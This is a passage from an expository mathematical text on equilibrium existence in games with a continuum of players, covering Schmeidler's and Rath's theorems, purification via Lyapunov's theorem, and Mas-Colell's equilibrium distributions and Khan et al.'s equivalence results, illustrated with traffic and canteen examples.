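As in the example of the two roads, the proof shows that the best-response map has a fixed point. But when payoffs depend on who does what, the map must act on whole profiles instead of lists of shares. The space of profiles has infinitely many dimensions, and Kakutani's theorem covers only finitely many. In 1952, Ky Fan and Irving Glicksberg extended the theorem to maps on any compact convex set in a suitable infinite-dimensional space. The map must still have the same three properties.

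**The set of profiles.** Two profiles count as the same if they differ only for a group of size zero. The set of profiles is convex, because averaging two profiles gives another. It is also compact in the weak topology, meaning here that every sequence of profiles has a subsequence that converges weakly to some profile. To construct this subsequence, we list all intervals with rational endpoints. The average probabilities in the first interval lie between 0 and 1, so they converge along some subsequence. The averages in the second interval converge along a further subsequence of that one, and so on. The first profile of the first subsequence, the second profile of the second and so on form a sequence whose averages converge in every listed interval, and therefore in every measurable group. The limits are the averages of some profile, so the sequence converges weakly to that profile.

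The weak topology is essential for this step. If we instead measured the distance between two pure profiles by the share of players who choose differently, the alternating profiles with 2, 4, 8, 16, … pieces would have no convergent subsequence, because half the population chooses differently in any two of them.

Let BR(f) be the set of best responses to f, meaning the profiles in which almost every player uses only actions that are best against f. This set isn't empty, because we can number the actions and have each player take the best action with the lowest number. By the measurability condition, the players who take each action form a measurable group, so these choices form a profile. BR(f) is convex for the same reason as in the road game.

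**Closed graph.** Suppose that gᵏ belongs to BR(fᵏ) for every k, that fᵏ converges weakly to f, and that gᵏ converges weakly to g. We have to show that g belongs to BR(f). Choose an action a and let J be the set of players for whom a is not a best reply to f. Each player in J has some action b that is strictly better than a against f. By continuity, b is also strictly better than a against fᵏ for all large enough k, so the player's probability of a under gᵏ is then zero. How large k must be depends on the player, but since probabilities never exceed 1, the average probability of a over J still converges to zero. By weak convergence, this average also converges to the average under g, which is therefore zero. So almost no player in J uses a under g. The same argument applies to every other action, so g belongs to BR(f).

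The Fan–Glicksberg theorem now gives a profile f in BR(f), which is an equilibrium. The proof cannot guarantee that f is pure, because a sequence of pure profiles can converge weakly to a mixed one.

### Theorem 2: a pure equilibrium exists if only the state matters

Schmeidler's Theorem 2 adds the assumption that payoffs depend on f only through its integral, the state x, which makes the game anonymous. The game then has an equilibrium in which almost every player uses a pure strategy.

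The two roads from the earlier example take 20 + 20x_A and 10 + 40x_B minutes. Road A runs over a high bridge and road B through a tunnel. Players below 0.2 would drive up to six minutes longer to avoid the tunnel, players above 0.8 would do the same to avoid the bridge, and the rest care only about time. At an even split both roads take 30 minutes, so players below 0.2 take A, players above 0.8 take B, and the 60 percent in between are indifferent. If each indifferent player takes either road with probability 1/2, road A's share is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, so these choices form a mixed equilibrium.

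We can purify it by sending players from 0.2 to 0.5 to road A and players from 0.5 to 0.8 to road B. The shares stay the same, so the travel times do too, and everyone is still on a road that is best for them. Keeping the shares the same would not be enough. If everyone below 0.5 took B and everyone else took A, the traffic would also split evenly, but 40 percent of the drivers would be on the road they want to avoid.

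The same method works for any mixed equilibrium f with finitely many actions. We first sort the players by which actions are best for them at the state x. With n actions, there are at most 2ⁿ − 1 such groups. Suppose one group has three best actions, and its average probabilities under f are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Because the population is atomless, we can cut the group into pieces with these proportions and give each piece one of the three actions. Doing this in every group gives a pure profile with the same state x. Other players affect a player's payoff only through the state, so each player's best actions haven't changed, and the pure profile is an equilibrium.

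Schmeidler used a more general result, which Aumann had published in 1965. Let B(i) be the set of player i's best actions at x, with each action written as a unit vector, so that the first of three actions is (1, 0, 0). A selection from B is a measurable function that chooses one element of B(i) for each player i. The integral ∫B is the set of integrals of all selections. If conv B(i) is the set of all mixtures of elements of B(i), Aumann's theorem states that, in an atomless population,

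∫ B dλ = ∫ conv B dλ.

In a mixed equilibrium, f is a selection from conv B, so x belongs to the right-hand side. By the theorem, x also belongs to the left-hand side, so some selection from B has integral x. That selection is a pure equilibrium.

Aumann's theorem relies on a 1940 theorem by Alexey Lyapunov. Lyapunov's theorem states that if ν₁, …, ν_m are atomless measures on the players, then the lists (ν₁(J), …, ν_m(J)), for all measurable groups J, form a convex and compact set. For example, suppose that ν₁ counts drivers, ν₂ measures the weight of their vehicles and ν₃ measures the fuel they use. The empty group gives the list (0, 0, 0) and the whole population gives the totals. By convexity, some group gives the midpoint, so it accounts for exactly half the drivers, half the weight and half the fuel. Artstein (1990), in *Yet another proof of the Lyapunov convexity theorem*, gives one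 of many proofs.

The integral of B is therefore convex, a result that *An elementary proof that integration preserves uppersemicontinuity* (Aumann, 1976) credits to Richter. By Lyapunov's theorem, for any two selections g and h there is a group J over which each integrates to exactly half its total. If the members of J follow g and everyone else follows h, the resulting selection has an integral equal to the average of the two. The same argument works for any other weights. So the indifferent drivers as a group can divide between the two roads in any proportion, even though each driver must take one road or the other.

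Khan, Rath and Sun (2006), in *The Dvoretzky-Wald-Wolfowitz theorem and purification in atomless finite-action games*, purify the equilibrium with another consequence of Lyapunov's theorem. Aryeh Dvoretzky, Abraham Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1951 that, with finitely many actions and finitely many atomless measures, for any mixed strategy there is a pure strategy that gives each action the same total as the mixed strategy does under every measure. They used this result to eliminate randomisation from statistical decisions and two-person zero-sum games. Khan, Rath and Sun remark that the literature on large games had apparently overlooked the theorem.

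Their proof uses a pure profile g with the same state and average payoff as the mixed equilibrium f. Under f, almost everyone receives the highest payoff available to them at that state, so they cannot receive more under g. Because the average payoffs are equal, no group of positive size can receive less either. Almost everyone's action under g is therefore a best response, and g is an equilibrium.

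### A game in which everyone must randomise

Schmeidler's paper also contains a game that satisfies all the conditions of Theorem 1 but has no pure equilibrium. Its payoff is |a − S_t|, as in the background section, where S_t is the lead of +1 over −1 among players below t. If S_t is positive, −1 yields 1 + S_t and +1 yields 1 − S_t. If S_t is negative, +1 yields more. So each player wants to do the opposite of what most players below them do, and is indifferent when those players are evenly divided.

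For a mixed profile, let p(s) be the probability that player s chooses +1. Then

S_t = ∫₀ᵗ (2p(s) − 1) ds.

S_t depends only on the average probability among players below t, so payoffs are continuous in the weak topology. S_t also varies continuously with t, so the set of players who prefer each action is measurable. By Theorem 1, the game has a mixed equilibrium. In one such equilibrium, everyone chooses +1 with probability 1/2, so S_t is zero for every t and everyone is indifferent.

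There is no other equilibrium, apart from changes to a group of size zero. Suppose that S_t is positive for some player t in an equilibrium. Since S starts at zero and changes continuously, there is a last point r before t at which it is zero. Between r and t it is positive, so almost every player there chooses −1. S therefore falls by t − r, so S_t = −(t − r), which is negative and contradicts the assumption. By the same argument with the signs reversed, S_t cannot be negative either.

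So S_t is zero for every t, and the average of p is 1/2 in every interval, which requires p(s) = 1/2 for almost every player s. In a pure equilibrium, the players choosing +1 would have to make up exactly half of every interval. No measurable set of players can do this, because around almost every point, very small intervals lie almost entirely inside the set or almost entirely outside it. Glycopantis notes that Schmeidler's own, rather dense proof also relies on the nonexistence of a certain measurable set.

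We can try to purify this equilibrium by having everyone below 1/2 choose +1 and everyone else choose −1. The state is still (1/2, 1/2), but S_t is now positive for every player strictly between 0 and 1, and almost everyone in the lower half would rather switch. Finer splits come closer to an equilibrium. If we divide the population into 100 equal intervals and assign +1 and −1 to them alternately, S_t never exceeds 0.01 and nobody can gain more than 0.02 by switching. But some players can still gain, however fine the split is.

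Versions with finitely many players do have pure equilibria. Glycopantis places players at equal distances along the interval and shows that alternating between +1 and −1 is an equilibrium. Each odd-numbered player is indifferent because the earlier players are evenly divided, and each even-numbered player chooses −1 because one more of the earlier players chooses +1 than −1. He attributes the lack of a pure equilibrium in the continuum to the fact that the alternating choices do not approach a measurable function as the number of players grows. They do converge in the weak topology, to the equilibrium in which everyone randomises.

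Suppose instead that each player wants to do the opposite of what most of the whole population does. Payoffs then depend only on the state, and every evenly divided profile is an equilibrium, including the one in which the lower half plays +1 and the upper half plays −1. In the original game, each player's payoff depends on a different average, so a pure profile would have to reproduce infinitely many averages at once.

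### Several averages and other strategy sets

In an intermediate class of games, payoffs depend on the averages of f over finitely many fixed groups. Schmeidler remarked that a pure equilibrium exists in these games too. The sorting method still works if we also separate the players by which fixed groups they belong to before cutting each resulting group into pieces.

For example, a pure equilibrium exists if the interval is divided into ten equal blocks and each player wants to do the opposite of what most players do in the blocks up to and including their own. If the lower half of each block chooses +1 and the upper half chooses −1, the choices balance by the end of every block, so everyone is indifferent. The same is true with ten thousand blocks. A pure equilibrium fails to exist only when each player has a cutoff of their own.

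Balder's *A unifying approach to existence of Nash equilibria* (1997) allows payoffs to depend on finitely many totals to which players can contribute different amounts. For instance, drivers might care about the exhaust fumes on each road, and some cars produce more than others. Splitting a group of indifferent drivers by size is then not enough, because half the drivers may produce more than half the fumes. Lyapunov's theorem guarantees a split that divides both the number of drivers and the amount of fumes in the right proportions. Balder first proves that a mixed equilibrium exists, then looks for a pure profile with the same totals and the same payoff for almost every player.

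Schmeidler also remarked that Theorem 1 still holds when each player's strategy set is any compact convex set in a finite-dimensional space, not just the set of probability lists, as long as the payoff is linear in the player's own strategy. If payoffs also depend on the others only through the integral of the profile, there is an equilibrium in which almost every player chooses an extreme point of their strategy set, meaning a point that does not lie between two others in the set. Theorem 2 is a special case, because the extreme points of the set of probability lists are the pure actions.

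Suppose, for example, that each household runs a heater for three hours a night, with at least one hour before midnight and one after. Its strategy set is the line segment from (1, 2) to (2, 1). If the price per hour in each period depends on average use, there is an equilibrium in which almost every household chooses one of the two ends rather than a point between them, such as (1.5, 1.5), though some households may have to choose one end and some the other.

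Balder extends Theorem 1 to infinite-dimensional strategy sets and to payoffs that are quasi-concave, rather than linear, in the player's own strategy. Quasi-concavity means that, for any payoff level, the strategies that give the player at least that payoff form a convex set, so each player's best responses still form a convex set.

### Nash's theorem as a special case

Theorem 2 is about pure equilibria in games with a continuum of players, but Schmeidler used it to derive the theorem on finite games that Nash proved in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (1950).

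A game with m players can be turned into a game with a continuum of players by replacing each player with a block of small players of total size 1/m. Each block has its own copies of the actions, so "heads" for the first block and "heads" for the second are different actions. The payoff from another block's actions is set so low that no small player ever chooses them. The state x then determines what share of a block plays each of its actions, which is m times the action's share of the population. A small player's payoff from one of their own block's actions is what the original player would expect from it if the other original players mixed in the proportions of their blocks. This payoff is continuous and depends only on x.

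In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The matcher wins 1 if the choices agree and loses 1 if they differ, and the other player has the opposite payoffs. Let H₁, T₁, H₂ and T₂ be the actions of the two blocks, with the matcher's block first. The payoffs are:

| Block | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Matcher | 2(x_H₂ − x_T₂) | 2(x_T₂ − x_H₂) |
| Opponent | 2(x_T₁ − x_H₁) | 2(x_H₁ − x_T₁) |

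If more of the matcher's block chose heads than tails, the whole opposing block would choose tails, and players in the matcher's block would then prefer tails as well. So each block must divide evenly, and each of the four actions has a share of 1/4. In the only equilibrium of the original game, the matcher and the opponent each choose heads with probability 1/2.

In general, Theorem 2 gives a pure equilibrium of the large game. If each original player chooses each action with probability equal to the share of their block that chooses it, these probabilities form a Nash equilibrium of the finite game. This is because small players choose every action with positive probability in equilibrium, so each such action is a best response. Milchtaich also interprets a mixed strategy as the shares of a player's copies that choose each action, rather than as a lottery. But his copies crowd one another,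 as in the canteen example, whereas here a small player's payoff does not depend on what the rest of their block does.

### Rath's direct proof

Schmeidler first finds a mixed equilibrium in the infinite-dimensional space of profiles and then makes it pure. Rath (1992), in *A Direct Proof of the Existence of Pure Strategy Equilibria in Games*, showed that neither step is necessary if payoffs depend only on the player's own action and the state. As Watanabe (1998), in *無限人非協力ゲームの均衡点の唯一性*, sets out the proof, it uses a map Γ from states to sets of states:

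Γ(x) = {∫ f dλ : f is a pure profile and f(i) is a best action at x for almost every i}.

Γ(x) contains every state that can result if every player responds to x with a best action. If x belongs to Γ(x), some pure profile with state x gives almost every player a best action at x, so that profile is an equilibrium.

In the game with the tunnel and the bridge, road A is 60x_A − 30 minutes slower than road B. If A has less than 40 percent of the traffic, everyone prefers it and its share in Γ(x) is 1. Between 40 and 50 percent, only the drivers who dislike the bridge prefer B, so A's share in Γ(x) is 0.8. At exactly 50 percent, the middle group is indifferent and the share can be anything from 0.2 to 0.8. It is 0.2 between 50 and 60 percent, and 0 above that. A fifth of the drivers are indifferent at exactly 40 and 60 percent, so the share can be anything from 0.8 to 1 at 40 percent and from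 0 to 0.2 at 60 percent. The only fixed point is the even split.

Because there are finitely many actions, the states form a finite-dimensional set, so Kakutani's theorem is enough. Γ(x) is nonempty because players can again take their lowest-numbered best action, and it is convex by Lyapunov's theorem.

Showing that the graph of Γ is closed is harder. Suppose that the states x¹, x², … converge to x and that the pure profile fᵏ is a best response to xᵏ for each k. Each player's action is eventually one of their best actions at x, but players may keep switching between several best actions, and then the profiles don't converge. Aumann's 1976 paper proves the lemma that deals with this. Suppose that the functions fᵏ are all bounded by one integrable function and that, for every player i, all limit points of the sequence f¹(i), f²(i), … lie in a set F(i). Then every limit point of the integrals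 ∫fᵏ is the integral of a selection from F.

For the profiles that alternate between A and B in ever finer pieces, F(i) contains both roads for every player, and the integral converges to an even split. The lemma implies that some pure profile has that integral, but this profile need not resemble the alternating ones. One such profile sends the lower half of the players to A and the upper half to B. Aumann called the lemma the deepest of those needed to prove that competitive equilibria exist in markets with a continuum of traders, and he wrote the note to give a simpler proof of it.

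Watanabe uses Γ to study when the equilibrium is unique. If no state leaves a group of positive size indifferent between two actions, Γ(x) contains exactly one state for every x, and each fixed point corresponds to exactly one equilibrium, ignoring differences in what a group of size zero does. The tunnel game with evenly spread dislikes satisfies this condition, but the game with the tunnel and the bridge does not, because 60 percent of the drivers are indifferent at the even split.

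There could still be several fixed points. Watanabe shows that at most one has all actions in use if the game has an outside option whose payoff is always zero, such as staying at home, and meets further conditions. One condition is that when people leave home for one road, no other road becomes less attractive relative to its alternatives. Another is that multiplying the traffic on all roads by the same factor never changes a player's strict preferences. That condition is very restrictive for commuters, since anyone who prefers driving to staying at home in light traffic must still prefer it when every road is several times as busy.

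Rath's proof also covers action sets that are compact subsets of a finite-dimensional space, if payoffs depend on the other players' actions only through their average. Khan, Rath and Sun (1994) showed with counterexamples, in *On the Existence of Pure Strategy Equilibria in Games*, that a pure equilibrium may not exist when there are uncountably many actions and payoffs can depend on the whole distribution of actions.

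## Mas-Colell's game: a distribution of payoff functions without named players

When players have uncountably many actions, Schmeidler's game may lack a pure equilibrium even if payoffs depend only on the population state. Andreu Mas-Colell's version has an equilibrium for every compact set of actions, and the proof is shorter. However, his version specifies only a distribution μ of payoff functions, not a list of players.

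Economists had already described markets in this way. Hart, Hildenbrand and Kohlberg (1974), in *On equilibrium allocations as distributions on the commodity space*, showed that if two atomless economies have the same distribution of traders' characteristics, any distribution of goods that competitive prices produce in one can be approximated arbitrarily closely by one that they produce in the other. Mas-Colell thought that specifying in advance which player has which payoff function made large games needlessly hard. He called such an assignment "a sort of straightjacket" because it creates measurability problems that have no substance (quoted in Khan, Rath and colleagues, *Large Distributional Games with Traits*).

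### The model

The set of actions is compact and may be infinite. Drivers might choose any departure time from 7 to 9 o'clock, in which case the state x is a probability distribution over departure times instead of a list of shares. A payoff function u(a, x) must be jointly continuous in the action and the state. States converge if the average of every continuous function of the action converges. So if everyone leaves one second after 8:00, then half a second after, then a quarter, these states converge to the one in which everyone leaves at 8:00. A payoff that depends on the share of drivers leaving at exactly 8:00 would jump in the limit, so the model excludes it. The model allows a payoff that depends on how many people leave around 8:00, if departures count gradually less the further they are from 8:00.

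Let U be the set of all continuous payoff functions. The distance between two of them is the largest difference between their values at any action and state. A game is a probability measure μ on U. An equilibrium distribution is a probability measure τ on pairs (u, a) of payoff functions and actions that meets two conditions:

- The marginal of τ on payoff functions is μ.
- If x is the marginal of τ on actions, τ gives full weight to the pairs for which u(a, x) ≥ u(b, x) for every action b.

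For the lunch crowd, some of whom dislike the climb to canteen B, this table is an equilibrium distribution:

| Payoff function | Canteen A | Canteen B | Canteen C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb is no trouble | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Climb costs five minutes | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Total | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1 |

The row totals are μ and the column totals are the state. All three waits are ten minutes, and nobody who minds the climb goes to B. Other equilibrium distributions have the same state. If 0.2 of the population moves from A to C in the upper row and 0.2 moves from C to A in the lower row, all the totals stay the same and everyone still plays a best action.

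Players without names can still have different payoff functions. In the game with the tunnel, each degree of dislike gives a different payoff function, and μ is the distribution of these functions. A common payoff plus a personal taste is a special case. Another μ could mix people who avoid crowds with people who seek them out.

The model excludes payoffs that refer to particular players. Schmeidler's game with the payoff |a − S_t| has no counterpart here, because "the players below t" is undefined without names. Khan and Sun (1987), in *On a Reformulation of Cournot-Nash Equilibria*, also point out that Mas-Colell's payoffs depend on the whole distribution of actions, whereas payoffs in Schmeidler's anonymous games depend on the average of the others' actions. For example, the average departure time is 8 whether all drivers leave at 8 or half leave at 7 and half at 9, but the roads are much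 emptier in the second case.

Each player is negligible even when the distribution puts positive weight on that player's payoff function. In the table, 60 percent of the population shares a payoff function, but each of these diners chooses separately.

### Existence of an equilibrium distribution

Mas-Colell proved that every such game has an equilibrium distribution. This holds for any μ, whether it is spread over a continuum of payoff functions or puts all its weight on one.

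Lacker and Ramanan (2017), in *Rare Nash Equilibria and the Price of Anarchy in Large Static Games*, give a short version of his proof, based on what a player could gain by switching. In terms of payoffs, this gain is

r(u, a, x) = max_b u(b, x) − u(a, x).

The gain r is never negative, and it is zero exactly when a is a best action. A joint distribution τ with marginal μ is therefore an equilibrium distribution exactly when the average of r over τ is zero, with r evaluated at the state of τ itself. In the road game, this average is the gap. In the lunch example, the profile that sent players 0.5 to 0.8 to canteen B included one fifth of the population who mind the climb. Each of them could save five minutes, so the average of r is one minute.

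Let D(μ) be the set of all joint distributions with marginal μ. For the lunch crowd, it consists of all tables with row totals 0.6 and 0.4. The set is not empty, because we can send everyone to the same canteen. It is convex, because averaging two tables doesn't change the row totals.

D(μ) is also compact. This is clear for finite tables but needs an argument in general, because U has infinitely many dimensions. For any ε > 0, some compact set of payoff functions contains all but at most ε of the weight of μ. The set of actions is compact too, so a single compact set of pairs (u, a) contains all but at most ε of the weight of every τ in D(μ). By Prokhorov's theorem, every sequence in D(μ) then has a convergent subsequence, and its limit still has marginal μ.

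For each τ in D(μ) with state x, let BR(τ) be the set of all σ in D(μ) that satisfy

∫ r(u, a, x) dσ(u, a) = 0.

These are the joint distributions in which everyone has a best response to the state of τ. (If payoffs have no common bound, we count gains above 1 as 1, which keeps the average finite and doesn't change when it is zero.) The map BR has the three properties that the fixed-point theorem requires:

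- BR(τ) is convex. The state x is fixed, so the average gain under a mixture of two distributions is the mixture of their average gains.
- BR(τ) is not empty, because we can give each payoff function one of its best actions at x. With infinitely many actions, these choices must also be measurable. Lacker and Ramanan use a selection theorem for this. Khan and Sun approximate μ by distributions on finitely many payoff functions, choose a best action for each function and take a limit.
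- The graph of BR is closed. The gain r is continuous in u, a and x together. So if τ_n and σ_n converge to τ and σ, and σ_n has an average gain of zero at the state of τ_n for every n, then σ has an average gain of zero at the state of τ.

The Fan–Glicksberg theorem now gives a τ that belongs to BR(τ). Under this τ, everyone plays a best response to the state that τ produces, so τ is an equilibrium distribution.

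Continuity also justifies approximating μ. Khan and colleagues prove that if the games μ_n converge to μ, and their equilibrium distributions τ_n converge to τ, then τ is an equilibrium distribution of μ. For the tunnel, we could replace the continuous range of dislikes with 10 values, then 100, then 1,000. Any limit of the resulting equilibrium distributions is an equilibrium distribution of the original game.

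Later versions of the theorem weaken its assumptions. Lacker and Ramanan let the available actions depend on a player's type, as they must when drivers have different origins and destinations. Khan's *On Cournot-Nash equilibrium distributions for games with a nonmetrizable action space* (1989) allows some jumps in payoffs, such as the jump when a road toll ends at 9:00 and drivers who leave at exactly 9:00 don't pay. Khan and Sun replace payoff functions with preferences, which may leave some pairs of actions unranked. If the set of actions is convex, preferences may also be circular, as long as no action is a mixture of actions that the player strictly prefers to it.

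### Why the proof needs no purification

Schmeidler and Rath both use Lyapunov's theorem to get the convexity needed for a pure equilibrium. Mas-Colell's proof gets convexity without the theorem, because when people with the same payoff function are indifferent between two canteens, τ can divide them in any proportion. The entries in the table are shares of people, so nobody has to randomize.

This interpretation is less convincing if μ is atomless, meaning that no single payoff function has positive weight. In the tunnel game, the drivers whose dislike is exactly 12 minutes then have size zero. A joint distribution could still split the drivers with each dislike evenly between the two roads, even though each dislike might belong to only one driver. Such a distribution looks like a mixed profile, and Balder's *A Unifying Pair of Cournot–Nash Equilibrium Existence Results* (2002) treats equilibrium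 distributions as a special kind of mixed equilibrium.

As Carmona (2005) notes in *On a Theorem by Mas-Colell*, an equilibrium distribution does not specify what any individual does. It also does not establish whether a given population of named players could produce it.

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues think that using distributions avoids part of the old difficulty with measurability in the proofs, but that Shapley's objection still applies.

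### Symmetric equilibria

An equilibrium distribution is symmetric if players with the same payoff function take the same action. Formally, this means that there is a measurable function h from payoff functions to actions such that τ puts all its weight on pairs of the form (u, h(u)). The tunnel game has a symmetric equilibrium distribution, in which h assigns road B to drivers with a dislike below ten minutes and road A to all others. The distribution in the lunch crowd's table is not symmetric, because each row has two positive entries.

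Mas-Colell also proved that a symmetric equilibrium distribution exists if there are finitely many actions and μ is atomless. Such a distribution may not exist if μ has an atom. For example, if all commuters have the same payoff function, a symmetric distribution puts everyone on one road, and everyone would then prefer the other.

The theorem follows almost immediately from Schmeidler's if we treat the payoff functions as the players. The population is then U, with μ as the measure of size, and player u has payoff function u. This population is atomless, so Schmeidler's theorem gives a pure equilibrium. A pure profile assigns one action to each payoff function, which is what a symmetric distribution does.

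Khan and Sun (1987), in *On Symmetric Cournot-Nash Equilibrium Distributions in a Finite-Action, Atomless Game*, prove a stronger result under the same conditions: every equilibrium distribution can be "symmetrized", meaning that some symmetric equilibrium distribution has the same state.

To see how, let x be the state of an equilibrium distribution τ, and let W_a be the set of payoff functions for which action a is best at x. We want to divide the payoff functions into sets V_a, one for each action, such that V_a lies inside W_a and has weight x_a. If everyone with a payoff function in V_a takes action a, the state is again x and everyone is taking a best action.

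Such a division is possible only if enough people find each action best or tied for best. Suppose that, at an even split between two roads, 20 percent of drivers strictly prefer A, 20 percent strictly prefer B and the rest are indifferent. Then W_A and W_B each have weight 0.8, more than the required 0.5, and together they contain everyone. In general, for any group of actions, the payoff functions for which at least one action in the group is best must have a total weight at least as large as the group's combined share. An equilibrium distribution satisfies this condition because everyone who takes an action in the group finds it best.

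The condition is also sufficient if μ is atomless. This is a version of the marriage lemma, a theorem about when each member of one group can be paired with a different acceptable member of another group. Béla Bollobás and Nicholas Varopoulos extended the lemma to infinite families of sets, and their version makes the argument work for countably many actions too.

### Two actions and a split that no profile can produce

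A two-action game from Khan and colleagues' 2017 paper on named and distributional games shows how an equilibrium distribution can fail to correspond to any profile. People can stay at home, for a payoff of 1/2, or go to a bar, for a payoff of 1 minus the share of the population that goes. Each player i in the unit interval receives i times these amounts. We can think of i as the player's stakes. If half the population goes, player 0.2 gets 0.1 from either action and player 0.8 gets 0.4.

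The stakes don't affect anyone's choice, except for player 0, who gets nothing either way. But they give each player a different payoff function, so μ is atomless. A profile is an equilibrium exactly when half the population goes to the bar, because everyone is then indifferent. Any joint distribution with marginal μ and an even split between the actions is an equilibrium distribution.

In one equilibrium, everyone below 1/2 stays at home and everyone else goes to the bar. Let τ₁ be the joint distribution it produces. If the two halves exchange actions, the state remains the same, but the joint distribution is different, because now the players with low stakes go to the bar. Call it τ₂. For any θ strictly between 0 and 1, the mixture

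τ_θ = θτ₁ + (1 − θ)τ₂

is also an equilibrium distribution. With θ = 1/2, half the people at every level of stakes stay at home and half go to the bar.

No profile in this game produces that distribution. Each level of stakes belongs to exactly one player, so the players who stay at home would have to make up half of every interval. No measurable set can do this, for the same reason that Schmeidler's game with the payoff |a − S_t| has no pure equilibrium. For other values of θ, the players who stay at home would have to make up a share θ of every interval below 1/2 and 1 − θ of every interval above it, which is also impossible.

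Khan and colleagues prove this differently. If μ is atomless, a symmetric equilibrium distribution is never a mixture of two different joint distributions with the same marginals. Each τ_θ is such a mixture, so it is not symmetric. But if every player has a different payoff function, every profile produces a symmetric distribution.

A different assignment of stakes makes the even mixture possible. Suppose player i has stakes of 2i if i is below 1/2 and 2i − 1 otherwise. The stakes are still evenly distributed between 0 and 1, so μ is the same, but each level now belongs to two players. For example, players 0.1 and 0.6 both have stakes of 0.2. If one player in each pair stays at home and the other goes to the bar, the result is τ_θ with θ = 1/2. This game still cannot produce the mixture with θ = 1/3, because the share of a pair that stays at home can only be 0, 1/2 or 1. Having three players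 at each level would make that mixture possible.

Every equilibrium distribution τ is produced by an equilibrium of some game with named players and the same μ. To construct one, we choose a measurable function that assigns a pair (u, a) to each player so that the pairs have distribution τ. The payoff functions u define the game, and the actions a define the equilibrium profile. Producing τ can be difficult only when the assignment of payoff functions to players is already fixed.

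### Three equivalence results

Let G be a named game with payoff distribution μ. Every equilibrium of G produces an equilibrium distribution of μ, because the comparison between actions is the same in both descriptions. In the other direction, Khan and colleagues start from an equilibrium distribution τ of μ and prove three results, which differ in how much of τ an equilibrium of G can reproduce.

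| Result | Equilibrium distributions covered | What some equilibrium of G reproduces | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak equivalence | Symmetric ones | τ itself | None |
| Quasi-equivalence | All | The state of τ | Finitely or countably many actions |
| Equivalence | All | τ itself | Some profile can realise any joint distribution with marginal μ |

Weak equivalence is easy to prove. If τ is symmetric, the function h assigns an action to each payoff function, so player i takes h(G(i)). But when μ has no symmetric equilibrium distribution, as with identical commuters, the result gives no information about G.

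Quasi-equivalence is usually enough, since payoffs depend only on the state. If μ is atomless, we first symmetrize τ, which keeps the state the same, and then apply weak equivalence. If many players share a payoff function, we first give them different stakes, as in the game with the bar. This makes the payoff distribution atomless without changing anyone's ranking of the actions, so the equilibria of the altered game are also equilibria of G. Multiplying zero by a stake changes nothing, so we give players who always receive zero different constants instead. The condition on the number of actions is also necessary, because named games with uncountably many actions may have no pure equilibrium.

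Carmona had already proved the corresponding result for players on the unit interval and used it to derive existence theorems for named games. With finitely or countably many actions, Mas-Colell's theorem gives an equilibrium distribution, and some pure equilibrium has the same state. Carmona could obtain all earlier results in this way except Schmeidler's and Rath's theorems for games with a continuum of actions, in which payoffs depend on the average action.

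Full equivalence holds in any atomless population with finitely or countably many payoff functions. The players who share a payoff function can then be divided into groups of the right sizes, one for each action if there are finitely many actions. For the lunch crowd, players on the unit interval can produce every table that is an equilibrium distribution. Carmona also proved this case, which holds even with uncountably many actions. So a named game with countably many continuous payoff functions has a pure equilibrium for any compact set of actions.

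If μ is atomless and the player space is the unit interval, only symmetric equilibrium distributions can be reproduced under every assignment of payoff functions to players. In the game with the bar, for example, a non-symmetric equilibrium distribution cannot be reproduced under one of the assignments. Reproducing a non-symmetric distribution under every assignment requires a saturated player space.

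### Games with traits

In all these games, players care only about what share of the population takes each action, except that with the traits Khan and colleagues add, they can also care about what kind of people take it.

Suppose that one fifth of all vehicles are trucks, and that half the traffic crosses a bridge while the rest takes a tunnel. If half the trucks use the bridge, trucks make up 20 percent of the traffic on it. If all of them do, they make up 40 percent. The share of vehicles on the bridge is the same in both cases, but a driver who dislikes trucks might take the bridge in the first case and the tunnel in the second.

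A player's payoff function determines what the player wants, while the player's trait affects how others react to the player's presence. Two truck drivers can have different payoff functions, and a truck driver can have the same payoff function as someone in a car. A game with traits is therefore a measure μ on pairs of traits and payoff functions. An equilibrium distribution is a joint distribution of traits, payoff functions and actions in which each action is best given the joint distribution of traits and actions.

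Khan and colleagues connect the model to the economists George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton's work on identity, in which a person's payoff depends on social categories and on how people in them are expected to behave. In the large game, one person's choice does not affect the pattern of behaviour in any category, but that pattern can affect everyone.

If there are finitely many traits, this is close to Schmeidler's remark about payoffs that depend on averages over fixed groups. The distributional model still has an equilibrium when traits vary continuously. Lacker and Ramanan's proof covers this case because their players' costs depend on the joint distribution of types and actions. The three equivalence results also hold, except that quasi-equivalence now means that an equilibrium of the named game reproduces the joint distribution of traits and actions. Quasi-equivalence requires both the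 set of traits and the set of actions to be finite or countable.

With a continuum of traits, a named game can lack a pure equilibrium even if it has only two actions. In an example from *Large Games with a Bio-Social Typology*, the trait is age, and each player chooses heads or tails, aiming to do the opposite of most younger players. This is essentially Schmeidler's game with the payoff |a − S_t|, but with ages instead of names. Mas-Colell's model can represent this game only when traits are added, because payoffs can then depend on age.

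The 2017 paper has a variant in which each player wants to avoid the action that younger players choose, and gives more weight to those who are much younger. The weight falls to zero as a younger player's age approaches the player's own, so the payoff stays continuous. If half the people of every age choose heads and half choose tails, both actions are equally good for everyone, so this is an equilibrium distribution. No pure profile can produce it on the unit interval, where each age belongs to a single player.

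## A game in which every player has two best actions

The unit interval can cause trouble even when players have no traits and don't care what anyone else does. He, Sun and Sun (2017), in *Modeling infinitely many agents*, show this with a game in which each player i between 0 and 1 chooses a number a between −1 and 1 and receives

u_i(a, x) = −(a + i)²(a − i)².

The payoff is zero if a is i or −i, and negative otherwise. Player 0.3, for example, is indifferent between 0.3 and −0.3 and prefers both to every other number. The state x has no effect on the payoff, so a profile is an equilibrium exactly when almost every player i chooses i or −i. There are many such profiles, including the one in which everybody chooses the positive number.

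### A state that no profile produces

Suppose every player i tosses a fair coin to choose between i and −i. This is a mixed equilibrium whose state is the uniform distribution on [−1, 1], so the share of any interval of actions is half its length. The actions between 0.3 and 0.4, for example, have a share of 5 percent. Only the players between 0.3 and 0.4, who are 10 percent of the population, would choose these actions, so half of these players must choose the positive number.

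No pure equilibrium has this state. Let C be the set of players who choose i rather than −i. Only the members of C choose actions in C, so the share of players choosing those actions is λ(C). Under the uniform distribution that share would be λ(C)/2, so λ(C) must be zero. By the same argument, the set of players who choose −i also has size zero. This is a contradiction, because the two sets together make up the whole population, which has size 1.

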